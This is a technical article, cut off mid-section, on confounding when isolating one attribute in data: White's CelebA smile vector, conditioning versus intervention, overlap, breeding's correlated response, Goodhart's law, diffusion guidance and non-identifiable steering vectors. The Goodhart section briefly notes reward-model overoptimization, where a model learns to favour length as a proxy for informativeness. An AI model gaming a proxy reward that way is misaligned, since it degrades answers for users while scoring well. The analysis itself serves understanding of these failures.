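# Confounding when isolating one attribute in training data, and why it undermines extrapolation

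## What it takes to isolate one attribute

Every example a machine-learning model learns from has many attributes. A face may be smiling, elderly, bearded or in shadow; a piece of writing has a topic, a length, a degree of politeness and an author of some level of skill. People often want to change one of these, the *target attribute*, and leave the rest alone, for instance by adding a smile to a face or making an answer more polite. In data that wasn't collected for this purpose, attributes occur together, so a model that learns the target attribute also learns the attributes that usually accompany it. Turning the target up then causes *off-target changes*, which are changes in attributes that were meant to stay fixed. This mixing is called *confounding*. Strictly, the word means an association produced by a common cause, but here it covers any association in the data that mixes the target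 attribute with others.

### The smile vector

Tom White encountered the problem while running an online service that automatically added smiles to photographs of faces or removed them (White, 2016, *Sampling Generative Networks*). The service used a generative model in which an encoder turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, a point in "latent space", and a decoder turns such a point back into a photograph. The model was trained on CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes.

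To get a "smile vector", White encoded the photographs and subtracted the average encoding of the unsmiling faces from the average encoding of the smiling ones. This is the *difference of means*. Adding the vector to the encoding of a new face and decoding the sum produces a smile, and subtracting it removes one. Any vector added in a model's internal space to raise or lower an attribute is an *attribute direction*. The method came from *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), which warned that it would have trouble with highly correlated attributes such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

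White had expected that sort of trouble, but not a link between smiling and gender. CelebA's labels divide the faces as follows.

| Share of all faces | Smiling | Unsmiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Women | 31% | 27% | 58% |
| Everyone | 48% | 52% | 100% |

Men therefore make up 35% of the smiling faces (17 out of 48) and 48% of the unsmiling ones (25 out of 52). Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the two groups have in equal measure. Maleness does not cancel, because the groups differ on it by 13 percentage points, and so the smile vector contains a little femaleness. When White's service subtracted the vector to remove a smile, the face came out looking more male. (White's prose gives the smiling rates as 42% for men and 58% for women, but those are the two groups' shares of the whole collection. The cells of the table give 40% and 53%.)

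White fixed this by repeating examples until the collection was balanced across both attributes, then taking the averages. In the proportions above, each smiling man has to count about 1.8 times as much as each smiling woman, a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. White's before-and-after pictures show the male features gone. The same method separated smiling from an open mouth, two attributes that are much more strongly correlated. In CelebA, 75% of smiling faces have an open mouth, against 23% of unsmiling ones. White then had one vector for each attribute and could vary them separately.

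All of this evidence comes from looking at pictures, which can mislead. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016) built a smile vector from 1,000 smiling and 1,000 unsmiling CelebA faces, without balancing other attributes, and reported that the other attributes stayed the same. They judged this from a few rows of examples, where a tilt of 13 points is easy to miss. Balancing doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) balanced both smiling and gender before computing a direction for heavy makeup (with a linear classifier instead of a difference of means). Moving along that direction still sometimes changed hair length or added or removed a beard.

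Balancing could not fix White's other failure. Models of this type produce blurry pictures, and CelebA has a label for blur, so White computed a blur vector and subtracted it. The pictures became sharper, but also brighter. White concluded that the people who labelled CelebA had tended to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White could not balance the data on it. White's explanation is plausible but untested. The dark photographs may actually have been blurry, because dim light requires long exposures. White could in principle have computed the missing brightness label from the pixels, but there is no formula for computing most of the attributes people care about.

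White avoided the labels by blurring a large set of training photographs with a standard filter, encoding the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracting one average from the other. Each blurred photograph had the same face, pose and lighting as its original, so everything except blur cancelled, and the pictures came out sharper without the added brightness. A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of one example that are meant to differ only in the target attribute.

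Researchers used the difference of means on face models in 2016 and now use it on language models, where they add an attribute direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. This is called *steering*. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour. Each pair contains two versions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour expressed and one with it suppressed. Pairing removes some confounding, but Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that systematic differences in topic, style or length can remain. In their small test on ten concepts, a variant of the difference of means lost 46% of its steering score when about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The vector it produced pointed mostly along the topic (a cosine of 0.85, where 1 would mean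 the same direction).

### Conditioning, intervening and overlap

The filter worked when the labels didn't because it set the attribute. *Conditioning* on an attribute means looking at examples that already have a given value of it, while *intervening* means setting the attribute to that value without changing its other causes. A difference of means is conditioning, because it compares people who happen to be smiling with people who happen not to be. The users of White's service wanted an intervention that would show the same person smiling.

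Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, illustrated the gap with mustaches. Ask a model of CelebA for faces conditional on a mustache and it should return only men. Put a mustache on whoever comes along, and the share of men stays where it was, at 42%. In symbols,

P(male | mustache) = 1, but P(male | do(mustache)) = P(male) = 0.42,

where "do" marks an intervention. The reasoning runs through a causal diagram in which gender influences mustaches and not the reverse. The joint probability then factors into P(gender) × P(mustache | gender). Setting the mustache by hand strikes out the second factor and leaves the first untouched. Their generator duly drew women with mustaches, which it had never seen in training.

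Kocaoglu and colleagues, however, supplied the diagram themselves rather than deriving it from the data, and they note that a wrong diagram would yield correct conditional distributions but wrong interventional ones. Data alone generally can't pick out the right diagram, because different diagrams can imply exactly the same joint distribution. A quantity is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer for it.

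Balancing can't make up for a combination of attributes that is missing from the data. All four cells of the smile table hold plenty of faces, but the data contains no women with mustaches, so that cell of a mustache table is empty, and repeating examples can't fill it. The requirement that the data contain every combination of attributes needed for a comparison is called *overlap*, or in statistics also positivity or common support. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) points out that taking more attributes into account makes it more believable that no confounder has been missed, but also makes overlap harder to satisfy. CelebA's 40 labels allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, but the dataset has only some 200,000 photographs.

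Here, *extrapolation* means using a model on attribute values, or combinations of values, that are absent from its training data. A common geometric definition instead counts a new example as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, roughly the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions practically no new example lies inside. Every use of an image model would then be extrapolation, and the term couldn't distinguish one use from another, so defining it by named attributes is more helpful. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) does this by withholding from training certain combinations of attributes, values in the middle of an attribute's range, or values beyond a threshold. It found large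 drops in performance in all three cases.

It is easy to amplify a confound by accident. Adding a smile vector at three times its length also adds three times the femaleness in it. Image generators that work from a text prompt or a label have a similar control, the *guidance scale*, which sets how strongly the generator pushes a picture towards the requested condition. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, make the general point for hospital data that a model comes with no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from its training set.

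### Four sources of correlation

Two attributes can be correlated in a dataset because something else causes both. In an example from Castro and colleagues, sunlight raises vitamin D and damages skin cells, so vitamin D levels predict skin damage even though taking supplements would not affect the damaged DNA. For *A Century of Portraits* (2015), Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues collected 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013. They found that smiles widened over the century while hairstyles went from finger waves to perms to long straight hair. Because the decade influences both, a smile direction from that collection would probably also make hairstyles somewhat more recent.

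The way training data is selected can create a correlation that doesn't exist outside it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then horror films in the data will have better scores than romantic comedies, even if the two genres are equally good overall. The correlation appears because genre and quality both affect whether a film is included.

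White attributed the link between gender and smiling in CelebA to "sampling bias". That may be part of it, but women also smile more than men in other collections. Ginosar and colleagues found the same difference throughout a century of yearbooks. *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* (2016) reports it in all seven news outlets it examined and cites a meta-analysis of 162 research reports with the same general result.

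Labellers may add to the gap. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used software to detect the two muscle movements that define a happy expression, raised cheeks and raised lip corners, after checking that it was equally accurate for men and women. Among faces showing both movements in AffectNet, a large collection from the web, labellers had called 86% of the women and 78% of the men happy. Two other web collections showed a difference in the same direction. Two laboratory collections showed no significant difference, but with about 1,000 photographs each, they could have been too small to reveal a modest one.

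Balancing the examples does not remove labeller bias. If labellers see happiness in fainter smiles on women's faces, the women labelled happy will still tend to have fainter smiles than the men, even when each group has equal numbers of men and women. Chen and Joo tried four existing debiasing methods, several designed for unbalanced collections, on a classifier trained with biased labels. These left between 49% and 129% of the original gap between men and women. A method that tied the classifier to the muscle measurements left 11%.

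Finally, one attribute may cause another. Smiling tends to open the mouth, and ageing turns hair grey. Such a link would persist even in a perfectly representative dataset with perfect labels, and whether to remove it depends on the goal.

### Deciding what to hold fixed

Suppose someone asks what a face would look like if the person were older. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) observes that a naive edit may change both hair colour and gender, since both correlate with age in the data. A correct edit would grey the hair somewhat, because ageing causes greying, but would not change the person's gender. A direction in latent space can't distinguish these two changes, because the space captures only associations between attributes. Denton and colleagues say that their latent space "contains no model of causation". Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to judge which associations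 are spurious in each application.

Isolating an attribute therefore requires deciding what else should stay the same. White chose to separate smiles from open mouths, which suits a photo editor with a separate slider for each. Someone simulating how people look when amused would let the mouth open along with the smile.

The same choice arises in medicine, where more is at stake. Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, studied programs that edit chest X-rays to show more pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Effusion often accompanies an enlarged heart or a partly collapsed lung, sometimes for physiological reasons and sometimes because of which patients get scanned. Zhou separates *simulation*, which should reproduce these accompanying findings, from *control*, which should change effusion while holding other findings approximately steady, and tests control against a fixed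 list of 14 findings. An unconstrained editor shifted the typical finding on the list by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Penalising such shifts reduced the figure to 0.20 and barely affected how steadily the effusion itself progressed. The scores come from an automatic classifier that may have learned to entangle the same findings, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. The list matters more than the exact sizes because, without one, there would be no way to say that the editor had done anything wrong.

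Several kinds of evidence show how badly confounding interferes. Mathematical analysis shows how far the other attributes must move under given assumptions, and which questions correlated data can't answer. In some experiments, researchers plant a correlation of known strength, so they know the right answer, but the data are artificial. Measurements of attribute directions in trained models, and fine-tuning experiments in which a model learns several traits together, are closer to practice, but the right answer is seldom known. Records of which responses people prefer, and the reward models trained on them, show which attributes correlate with human approval. Trials of remedies, such as reweighting the data or rewriting texts in pairs, test both whether the remedy works and whether confounding was the cause, because breaking the correlation should shrink any off-target change that confounding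 produces.

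## Theory of how far the other attributes move

White's smile vector contained a little femaleness, and a simple formula gives the amount. It also covers attributes that vary by degree, such as age or politeness. Let a be the target attribute and b any other attribute. A straight line that passes through both averages and predicts b from a with slope β has an average squared error of

Var(b) − 2β·Cov(a,b) + β²·Var(a).

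Here Var(a), the variance, is the average squared distance of a from its mean, and Cov(a,b), the covariance, is the average product of the two attributes' distances from their means. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to β is zero, which happens at β = Cov(a,b)/Var(a). Among examples in which a is higher by δ, the expected change in b is therefore

δ · Cov(a,b) / Var(a).

For a yes-or-no attribute, the covariance divided by the variance is again the difference of means. In CelebA, the covariance of smiling and maleness is 0.17 − 0.48 × 0.42, or about −0.032, and the variance of smiling is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25. Their ratio is about −0.13, which is the 13-point gap in the share of males between smiling and unsmiling faces.

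The formula is easiest to use with standardised attributes, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both variances are then 1, so the slope equals the correlation. If a and b have a correlation of 0.6, examples at a = +4 have an average b of +2.4.

Setting a to +4 by hand can have a quite different effect on b from finding an example where a is already +4. Suppose a hidden common cause c produces the whole correlation, and each attribute has a correlation of about 0.77 with c (0.77 × 0.77 is roughly 0.6). An example found at a = +4 probably has a high c, about 3.1 on average, which raises b to about 2.4. Setting a to +4 doesn't change c, so b stays at 0. If a also had a small effect of its own on b, say 0.2 per unit, setting a to +4 would raise b by 0.8. If the overall correlation were still 0.6, b would still average 2.4 in examples found at a = +4, and confounding would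 account for the other 1.6.

### Many small correlations

A correlation of 0.1 with the isolated attribute shifts another attribute only slightly, but these small shifts add up across many attributes. The correlation between smiling and maleness in CelebA is only slightly stronger, at −0.13.

Take 64 other attributes, independent of one another, each with a correlation of 0.1 with the target. Raising the target by δ moves each of them by 0.1δ. Because they are independent, they can serve as perpendicular axes, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of their combined movement:

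√(64 × (0.1δ)²) = 8 × 0.1δ = 0.8δ.

The off-target change is 0.8 times as long as the intended one, so the example moves at about 39 degrees to the intended direction. At δ = 4, no other attribute has moved by more than 0.4 standard deviations. Someone who checked the 64 attributes one at a time, on a modest number of examples, could easily conclude that none had changed.

If the other attributes are independent of one another, the off-target change can't be longer than the intended one. Their squared correlations with the target add up to the share of the target's variance that they jointly predict, which can't exceed 1. At most 100 attributes could therefore have a correlation of 0.1 each, and with all 100 the two changes would be equally long. This limit no longer holds if the attributes are even slightly correlated with one another. For example, 400 attributes with correlations of 0.01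 among themselves can each have a correlation of 0.1 with the target, which makes the off-target change twice as long as the intended one. These lengths count a standard deviation of every attribute equally, though people may care about some attributes more than others.

### Correlated response in breeding

Breeders use the same formula. When they choose parents for one trait, other traits also change in the offspring. They call this the *correlated response to selection*. In his lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits*, Walsh (2021) calculates the change in trait y by multiplying the change in the selected trait x by Cov(A_x, A_y)/Var(A_x). A is an animal's "breeding value", roughly the part of a trait that it passes on to its offspring. If both changes are measured in genetic standard deviations, the multiplier is the genetic correlation, and *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing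 tail and ear damage in pigs* uses the formula in that form.

The correlation between two measured traits can mislead about how far one will move when breeders select on the other. In one of Walsh's examples, the chosen parents are 10 units above average on x and happen to be 5 above average on y. Half of the advantage in x is heritable, so the offspring gain 5 units on x. Their change in y could be positive, negative or zero, even though three-tenths of the variation in y is heritable, which would suggest a gain of 1.5. Good feed, for instance, might have raised both traits in the parents without changing anything they pass on. As with the difference between conditioning and intervening, an association in the data carries over to an intervention only if it runs through the mechanism that the intervention acts on.

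American Holstein cattle are a well-documented case. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Cows also came to need about 30 days longer to conceive, although nobody was selecting for lower fertility. The University of Minnesota had kept one line of Holsteins unselected since 1964, under the same management as a line selected for milk. The unselected line changed in neither milk yield nor fertility, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. Changes in feeding or housing can't explain this difference, and neither can a lack of selection for fertility, because both lines shared these conditions.

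The size of the effect varies between populations, so a slope estimated from one dataset may not hold in another. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, found a genetic correlation of −0.38 between conception and protein yield in Israeli cows. By the formula, a gain of one genetic standard deviation in protein would lower conception by 0.38 genetic standard deviations. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found correlations too small to distinguish from zero, and suggests that differences in herd management may explain the disagreement.

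### Why distance makes matters worse

In the linear formula, the off-target change is a fixed fraction of the intended change, the same at a = +4 as at a = +1. A larger intended change is still riskier because less data supports it.

If the attributes are normally distributed, about one example in 32,000 reaches a = +4, so a collection the size of CelebA would have around six. Among examples at a = +4, b has an average of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A value of 0 is three standard deviations below that average, and only about one in 740 of these examples has b that low. The data therefore almost certainly lacks the example somebody wants, with a at +4 and b unchanged, even though overlap is adequate near the middle of the data.

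The confounded result is also more typical of the data than the correct one. Using a distance that accounts for the correlation, the confounded result (a = 4, b = 2.4) is 4 standard deviations from the centre of the data, while the correct result (a = 4, b = 0) is 5 away and has a probability density about 90 times lower. Training a generator to produce likely examples therefore favours the confounded result.

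### Goodhart's law

People often optimize for a *proxy*, such as a label, a classifier's score or a human rating, in place of the attribute they want. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The usual wording of *Goodhart's law* comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

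*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways in which this happens. In the *regressional* form, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, so choosing cases with a high M selects for both high G and high noise. Under the linear formula, G is expected to rise by Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(noise)) for each unit of M, so if the two variances are equal, half of any gain in M is expected to be noise. With confounding, another attribute takes the place of the noise. For example, if a politeness score partly measures formality, choosing the highest-scoring texts also raises formality.

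Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because G still rises on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score for the noise it probably contains.

Even when two attributes are correlated, the case highest in one may not be the highest in the other. *why the tails come apart*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that many thousands of American men are taller than the average National Basketball Association player but do not play in the league. The essay explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent, normally distributed traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. For every 10 people 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, about 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5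 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.0. Their totals are 5.5 and 6.0, so the richest person probably comes from the less intelligent group, even though the more intelligent group is richer on average.

Selection also weakens the correlation among the cases that remain. In normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.6 across the whole population falls to about 0.23 within the top 1% on one of the measures. The slope is still 0.6, so the formula still predicts averages correctly, but ranking on one measure predicts ranking on the other much less well.

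How bad this gets depends on how often extreme errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) again takes the proxy M to be the goal G plus an independent error, and studies the correlation between M and G among the top cases on M. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but very slowly. By the paper's rough rule, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 stays useful until only about one case in fifty billion is selected.

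When the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, and has a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation at the top becomes negative, so pushing M higher lowers G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that under heavy-tailed errors, selecting more narrowly than about the top 14% can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.99, as can selecting more narrowly than the top half when it is 0.9. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the favourable case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful, and notes that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. Correlated measures also don't always separate at the extremes. A commenter on the LessWrong essay gives the example of market sectors that are largely uncorrelated in ordinary times but crash together.

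In the *extremal* form, selection moves cases into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen, the first being that the fitted model is too simple. Suppose the true average of b is 0.6a + 0.02a³. At a = 1, the cubic term adds only 0.02, which is easy to miss among ordinary variation. At a = 4, it adds 1.28, so b averages 3.68 instead of the 2.4 that the linear term gives. If the cubic term were negative, b would average 1.12.

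Extrapolation can also fail because of a change of regime, where even a perfect model of the observed range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

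Selection can change the correlation between two traits. Weller and colleagues explain that gene variants that improve both selected traits spread first, leaving those that help one and harm the other. In a simulation of 50 generations of cattle, *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* found that the correlation between milk and fertility fell from about 0.65 to 0.34, even though every variant in that scenario was good for both traits. Such shifts don't always make a trend nonlinear. In the real Holsteins, milk yield rose and fertility fell in nearly straight lines for 40 years.

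Both of these forms arise from selection alone. Manheim and Garrabrant's *causal* form arises when somebody intervenes on the proxy, as when a teacher alters test scores without students learning any more than before. A common cause can create the same problem. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) raises the possibility that informative answers tend to be long and a model learns to reward length.

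### Guidance multiplies probabilities

Steering adds a vector, but the guidance scale in an image generator is designed to multiply probabilities, which can change the mix of pictures much faster. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture x given a request y is proportional to p(x)·p(y|x). The first factor is how common the picture is, and the second is how probable the request is, given the picture. Guidance raises the second factor to a power w, the guidance scale:

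p_w(x|y) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^w.

At w = 0 the request has no influence, and w = 1 is ordinary conditioning. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which introduced the method that most image generators now use, sets w one lower, so w = 2 in that paper is w = 3 here.

Suppose someone asks for a picture of a birthday party. Half of the pictures that might qualify are indoors and half are outdoors. The indoor ones score p(y|x) = 0.9 on the request and the outdoor ones score 0.6, perhaps because captions less often describe outdoor gatherings as birthday parties. The ratio of indoor to outdoor pictures in the output is then (0.9/0.6)^w, or 1.5^w.

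| Guidance scale w | Indoor : outdoor ratio | Indoor share | Outdoor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% | 23% |
| 7.5 | 20.9 | 95% | 5% |

Each extra unit of w multiplies the ratio by 1.5, although the request didn't call for an indoor party and an outdoor one would also have been a good answer. The shift comes entirely from the difference in scores. If every suitable picture scored 1 and every unsuitable one 0, raising the scores to a power would have no effect.

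Guidance can move b even when the request does not favour b directly. Suppose log p(y|x) depends only on a and rises with it at a constant rate k over the relevant range. In jointly normal data, guidance then raises the average of a by wk·Var(a) and the average of b by wk·Cov(a,b). The average of b therefore moves Cov(a,b)/Var(a) times as far as the average of a, as in the linear case. With standardised attributes and a correlation of 0.6, a guidance scale that raises the average of a to +4 raises the average of b to +2.4.

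Real generators do not draw exactly from p_w. Most are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the model estimates the direction in which pictures become more probable, once with the request and once without it. The sampler takes the estimate without the request and adds w times the difference between the two. When w is above 1, the result goes past the estimate made with the request, much like adding a smile vector at more than its normal length.

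That combination would be correct for finished pictures, but the sampler applies it to noisy ones. Reweighting pictures and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise and then reweighting. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, prove that this difference affects the sampler's output. In their simplest example, two classes of data occupy separate intervals on a line. Every point in the requested class fits the request perfectly, so p_w is the same for every w above 0. But as w grows, the sampler's output crowds towards the end of the interval farthest from the other class.

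Chidambaram and colleagues also show that, however small the error in the estimated directions, there are cases where a large enough w sends most outputs outside the range of the data. Jin and colleagues prove a similar outward drift for classes at the edge of a mixture of normal distributions. The 95:5 split therefore describes the distribution that guidance is meant to produce, and how far a particular generator drifts from it has to be measured.

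### Which results need linearity or normality

| Result | Needs a linear relationship? | Needs normality? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| b changes by δ·Cov(a,b)/Var(a) on average | Yes, unless a is a yes-or-no attribute | No | The slope comes from the same population |
| b stays at 0 when somebody sets a | No | No | a does not cause b |
| 64 correlations of 0.1 give a change of 0.8δ | Yes | No | The 64 attributes are independent |
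| About six examples in 200,000 reach +4 | No | Yes | None |
| A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.23 in the top 1% | Yes, and joint normality ensures it | Yes | None |
| A 60:40 mix becomes 95:5 at w = 7.5 | No | No | Scores are equal within each group, and the sampler is exact |

Joint normality guarantees a linear relationship, but a relationship can be linear without it. When the relationship is curved, the average of a is not enough to predict the average of b. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on breeding, makes this point about parents and offspring. Under the cubic curve above, a group with every member at a = 2 has an average b of 1.36. A group with half its members at 0 and half at 4 has the same average a, but its average b is 1.84.

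## Theory of what correlated data cannot settle

The formulas above give the average distance other attributes move when the target attribute moves. They don't separate attributes that always occur together, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Whether attributes can be separated depends on which combinations of them the data contain and on what the analyst is willing to assume.

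### Attributes that only occur together

*Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. Four yes-or-no attributes can form 16 combinations, but the data contain only 0000, with every attribute absent, and 1111, with every attribute present. If the attributes are male, smiling, blond and wearing glasses, the data contain only unsmiling, non-blond women without glasses and smiling, blond men with glasses.

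Suppose one number in a model's encoding of each picture averages 0 in the first group and 8 in the second. The data fix the total difference at 8, but any contributions from the four attributes that add up to 8 fit equally well. Being male could contribute all 8 (explanation A), or each attribute could contribute 2 (explanation B).

| Combination (male, smiling, blond, glasses) | In the data? | Average under A | Average under B |
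|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1111 | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| 1000 | No | 8 | 2 |
| 0111 | No | 0 | 6 |

With a million more pictures of the same two kinds, we could measure the 0 and the 8 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation is right. Demirel and colleagues call this *support confounding*, where the support is the set of combinations that occur in the data. In such a collection, the difference of means for smiling is the same vector as the difference of means for glasses. White's reweighting can't help, because there are no pictures of the other 14 combinations to reweight.

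Five of the 16 combinations are enough to compare attributes one at a time. Demirel and colleagues define *reference coverage* as having one reference combination in the data, plus every combination that differs from it in a single attribute. With 0000 as the reference, the others are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. The difference between 0100 and 0000 is the effect of smiling on a woman with neither blond hair nor glasses. This assumes the list of attributes is complete. If the smiling pictures were also brighter and nobody had recorded brightness, the comparison would mix the two, as White's blur vector did.

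A smaller set is not enough without further assumptions. Four yes-or-no attributes have eight values in total, and the starting combination includes four of them. Each further combination that differs from an earlier one in a single attribute can add only one new value, so four more combinations are needed. The same counting applies to attributes with more values. One of their datasets, of microscope images, has 4 cell types and 1,138 gene-silencing treatments. Reference coverage would take 1 + 3 + 1,137 = 1,141 of the 4,552 possible combinations.

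Reference coverage doesn't show what an unseen combination looks like. Suppose being male raises the number by 2 from the reference, and so does smiling. Smiling men might average 4, but could also average 1 or 9, because a smile may change a man's face differently from a woman's. Demirel and colleagues conclude that no score computed from the observed data alone can certify a generator's pictures of an unseen combination. Their own score checks only whether a picture looks realistic and lies closer to real examples of each requested value than to examples of the alternatives.

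To use more of the data, that score compares a picture with averages taken over all contexts, as a difference of means does. These pooled averages can replace the fixed-context ones if the average contribution of the other attributes is the same at every value of the attribute in question. In CelebA, the two kinds of average led to the same decision for at least 99% of pictures on each of the four attributes. Agreement was 80% for 20 gene-silencing treatments with similar effects. These decisions depend only on which average is nearer, which is a lenient test. Apart from a shift common to both values of an attribute, the pooled CelebA averages differed from the fixed-context ones by 9% to 19% of the distance between the two values. An error of that size seldom changes which average is nearer, but using the difference between pooled averages as an attribute direction adds the error to every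 picture.

### Overlap with many attributes

Statisticians who estimate effects from non-experimental data express overlap as a probability. Let x stand for an example's other attributes, and let e(x) be the share of examples with those attributes that also have the target attribute. Overlap requires

0 < e(x) < 1

for every x that occurs. In the data with only 0000 and 1111, the other three attributes reveal the target with certainty, so e(x) is always 0 or 1. Estimating an effect also requires *unconfoundedness*, which means that no unrecorded attribute influences both the target and the outcome.

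An e(x) of 0.001 satisfies the condition but is of little practical use, because one example with the target attribute then has to stand in for a thousand. Many methods therefore need *strict overlap*, in which e(x) stays between some η and 1 − η, for instance between 10% and 90%. D'Amour and colleagues work out what this implies when there are many attributes. Suppose half the examples have the target, and within each half the other p attributes are independent with a standard deviation of 1. For η = 0.1, the average gap between the two halves, taken over all p attributes, can be at most

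√(1/(0.1 × 0.9) − 4) / √p ≈ 2.67/√p.

With 100 attributes, the limit is 0.27 standard deviations, and with 10,000 it is 0.027. If the halves differed by 0.2 standard deviations on every attribute, strict overlap would be impossible with more than 177 attributes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls strict overlap a strong requirement for studies with many recorded attributes.

The limit tightens because hundreds of weak clues, such as a slightly higher voice or a slightly longer sentence, can together identify the target. If e(x) always lies between 10% and 90%, no classifier can predict the target from the other attributes with more than 90% accuracy. An analyst can therefore test for violations of strict overlap by training a classifier. If it is right 99% of the time on new examples, strict overlap at that level has failed.

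One response is to discard the examples whose e(x) is too extreme, but D'Amour and colleagues show that this can remove most of the data. If a classifier reaches 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the examples can have an e(x) between 10% and 90%. The result then applies only to the examples that remain, which may be unusual. Keeping all the examples and reweighting them gives a few rare examples enormous weights.

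The requirement is milder in some kinds of data. If a few underlying factors drive all the attributes, a thousand measurements may contain only a few separate pieces of information, and the 2.67/√p limit no longer applies. If the target depends on only a few of the other attributes, overlap in those few is enough. An analyst can also assume that the effect is the same for everyone, estimate it where overlap holds and apply it elsewhere. That assumption rules out interactions, such as a smile changing men's faces differently from women's, and testing it would require the missing examples.

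### Attributes without labels

Reference coverage and overlap both assume that the attributes are labelled. *Unsupervised disentanglement* instead trains a model on unlabelled examples, with the aim of giving each attribute its own coordinate in the model's internal space. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible in general, even if the attributes are independent.

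A rotation shows why. Let smile width z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Define two new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The coordinates u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation. A generator that takes z₁ and z₂ can be rewritten to take u₁ and u₂ and undo the rotation first, and it will produce each picture just as often as before. But raising u₁ alone both widens the smile and brightens the picture. The pictures don't show which pair of coordinates is the natural one. For any two or more independent attributes whose joint distribution has a density, normal or not, the theorem constructs a mixed set of coordinates that fits equally well.

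An infinite supply of pictures wouldn't help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. The theorem assumes that any generator is possible and that the method sees only unlabelled examples. The commentary leaves open that some methods could succeed in practice, because real data may have structure that leads them to the right coordinates. The proof applies to independent attributes, so removing every correlation from a dataset would not be enough to identify its attributes. Identifying them also requires something else, such as labels, pairs or an assumption about the generator. The proof does not cover dependent attributes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects a similar result for them without proving it, and researchers have since tested unsupervised methods on data with planted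 correlations.

### Steering vectors with the same effect

Steering does use labels, in the form of contrasting prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs still don't single out one vector. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations at one layer into a change in the model's *logits*, its scores for each possible next word or word fragment. Adding a vector v at strength α changes the logits by about αJv. If v₀ is a direction with no influence on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

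J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

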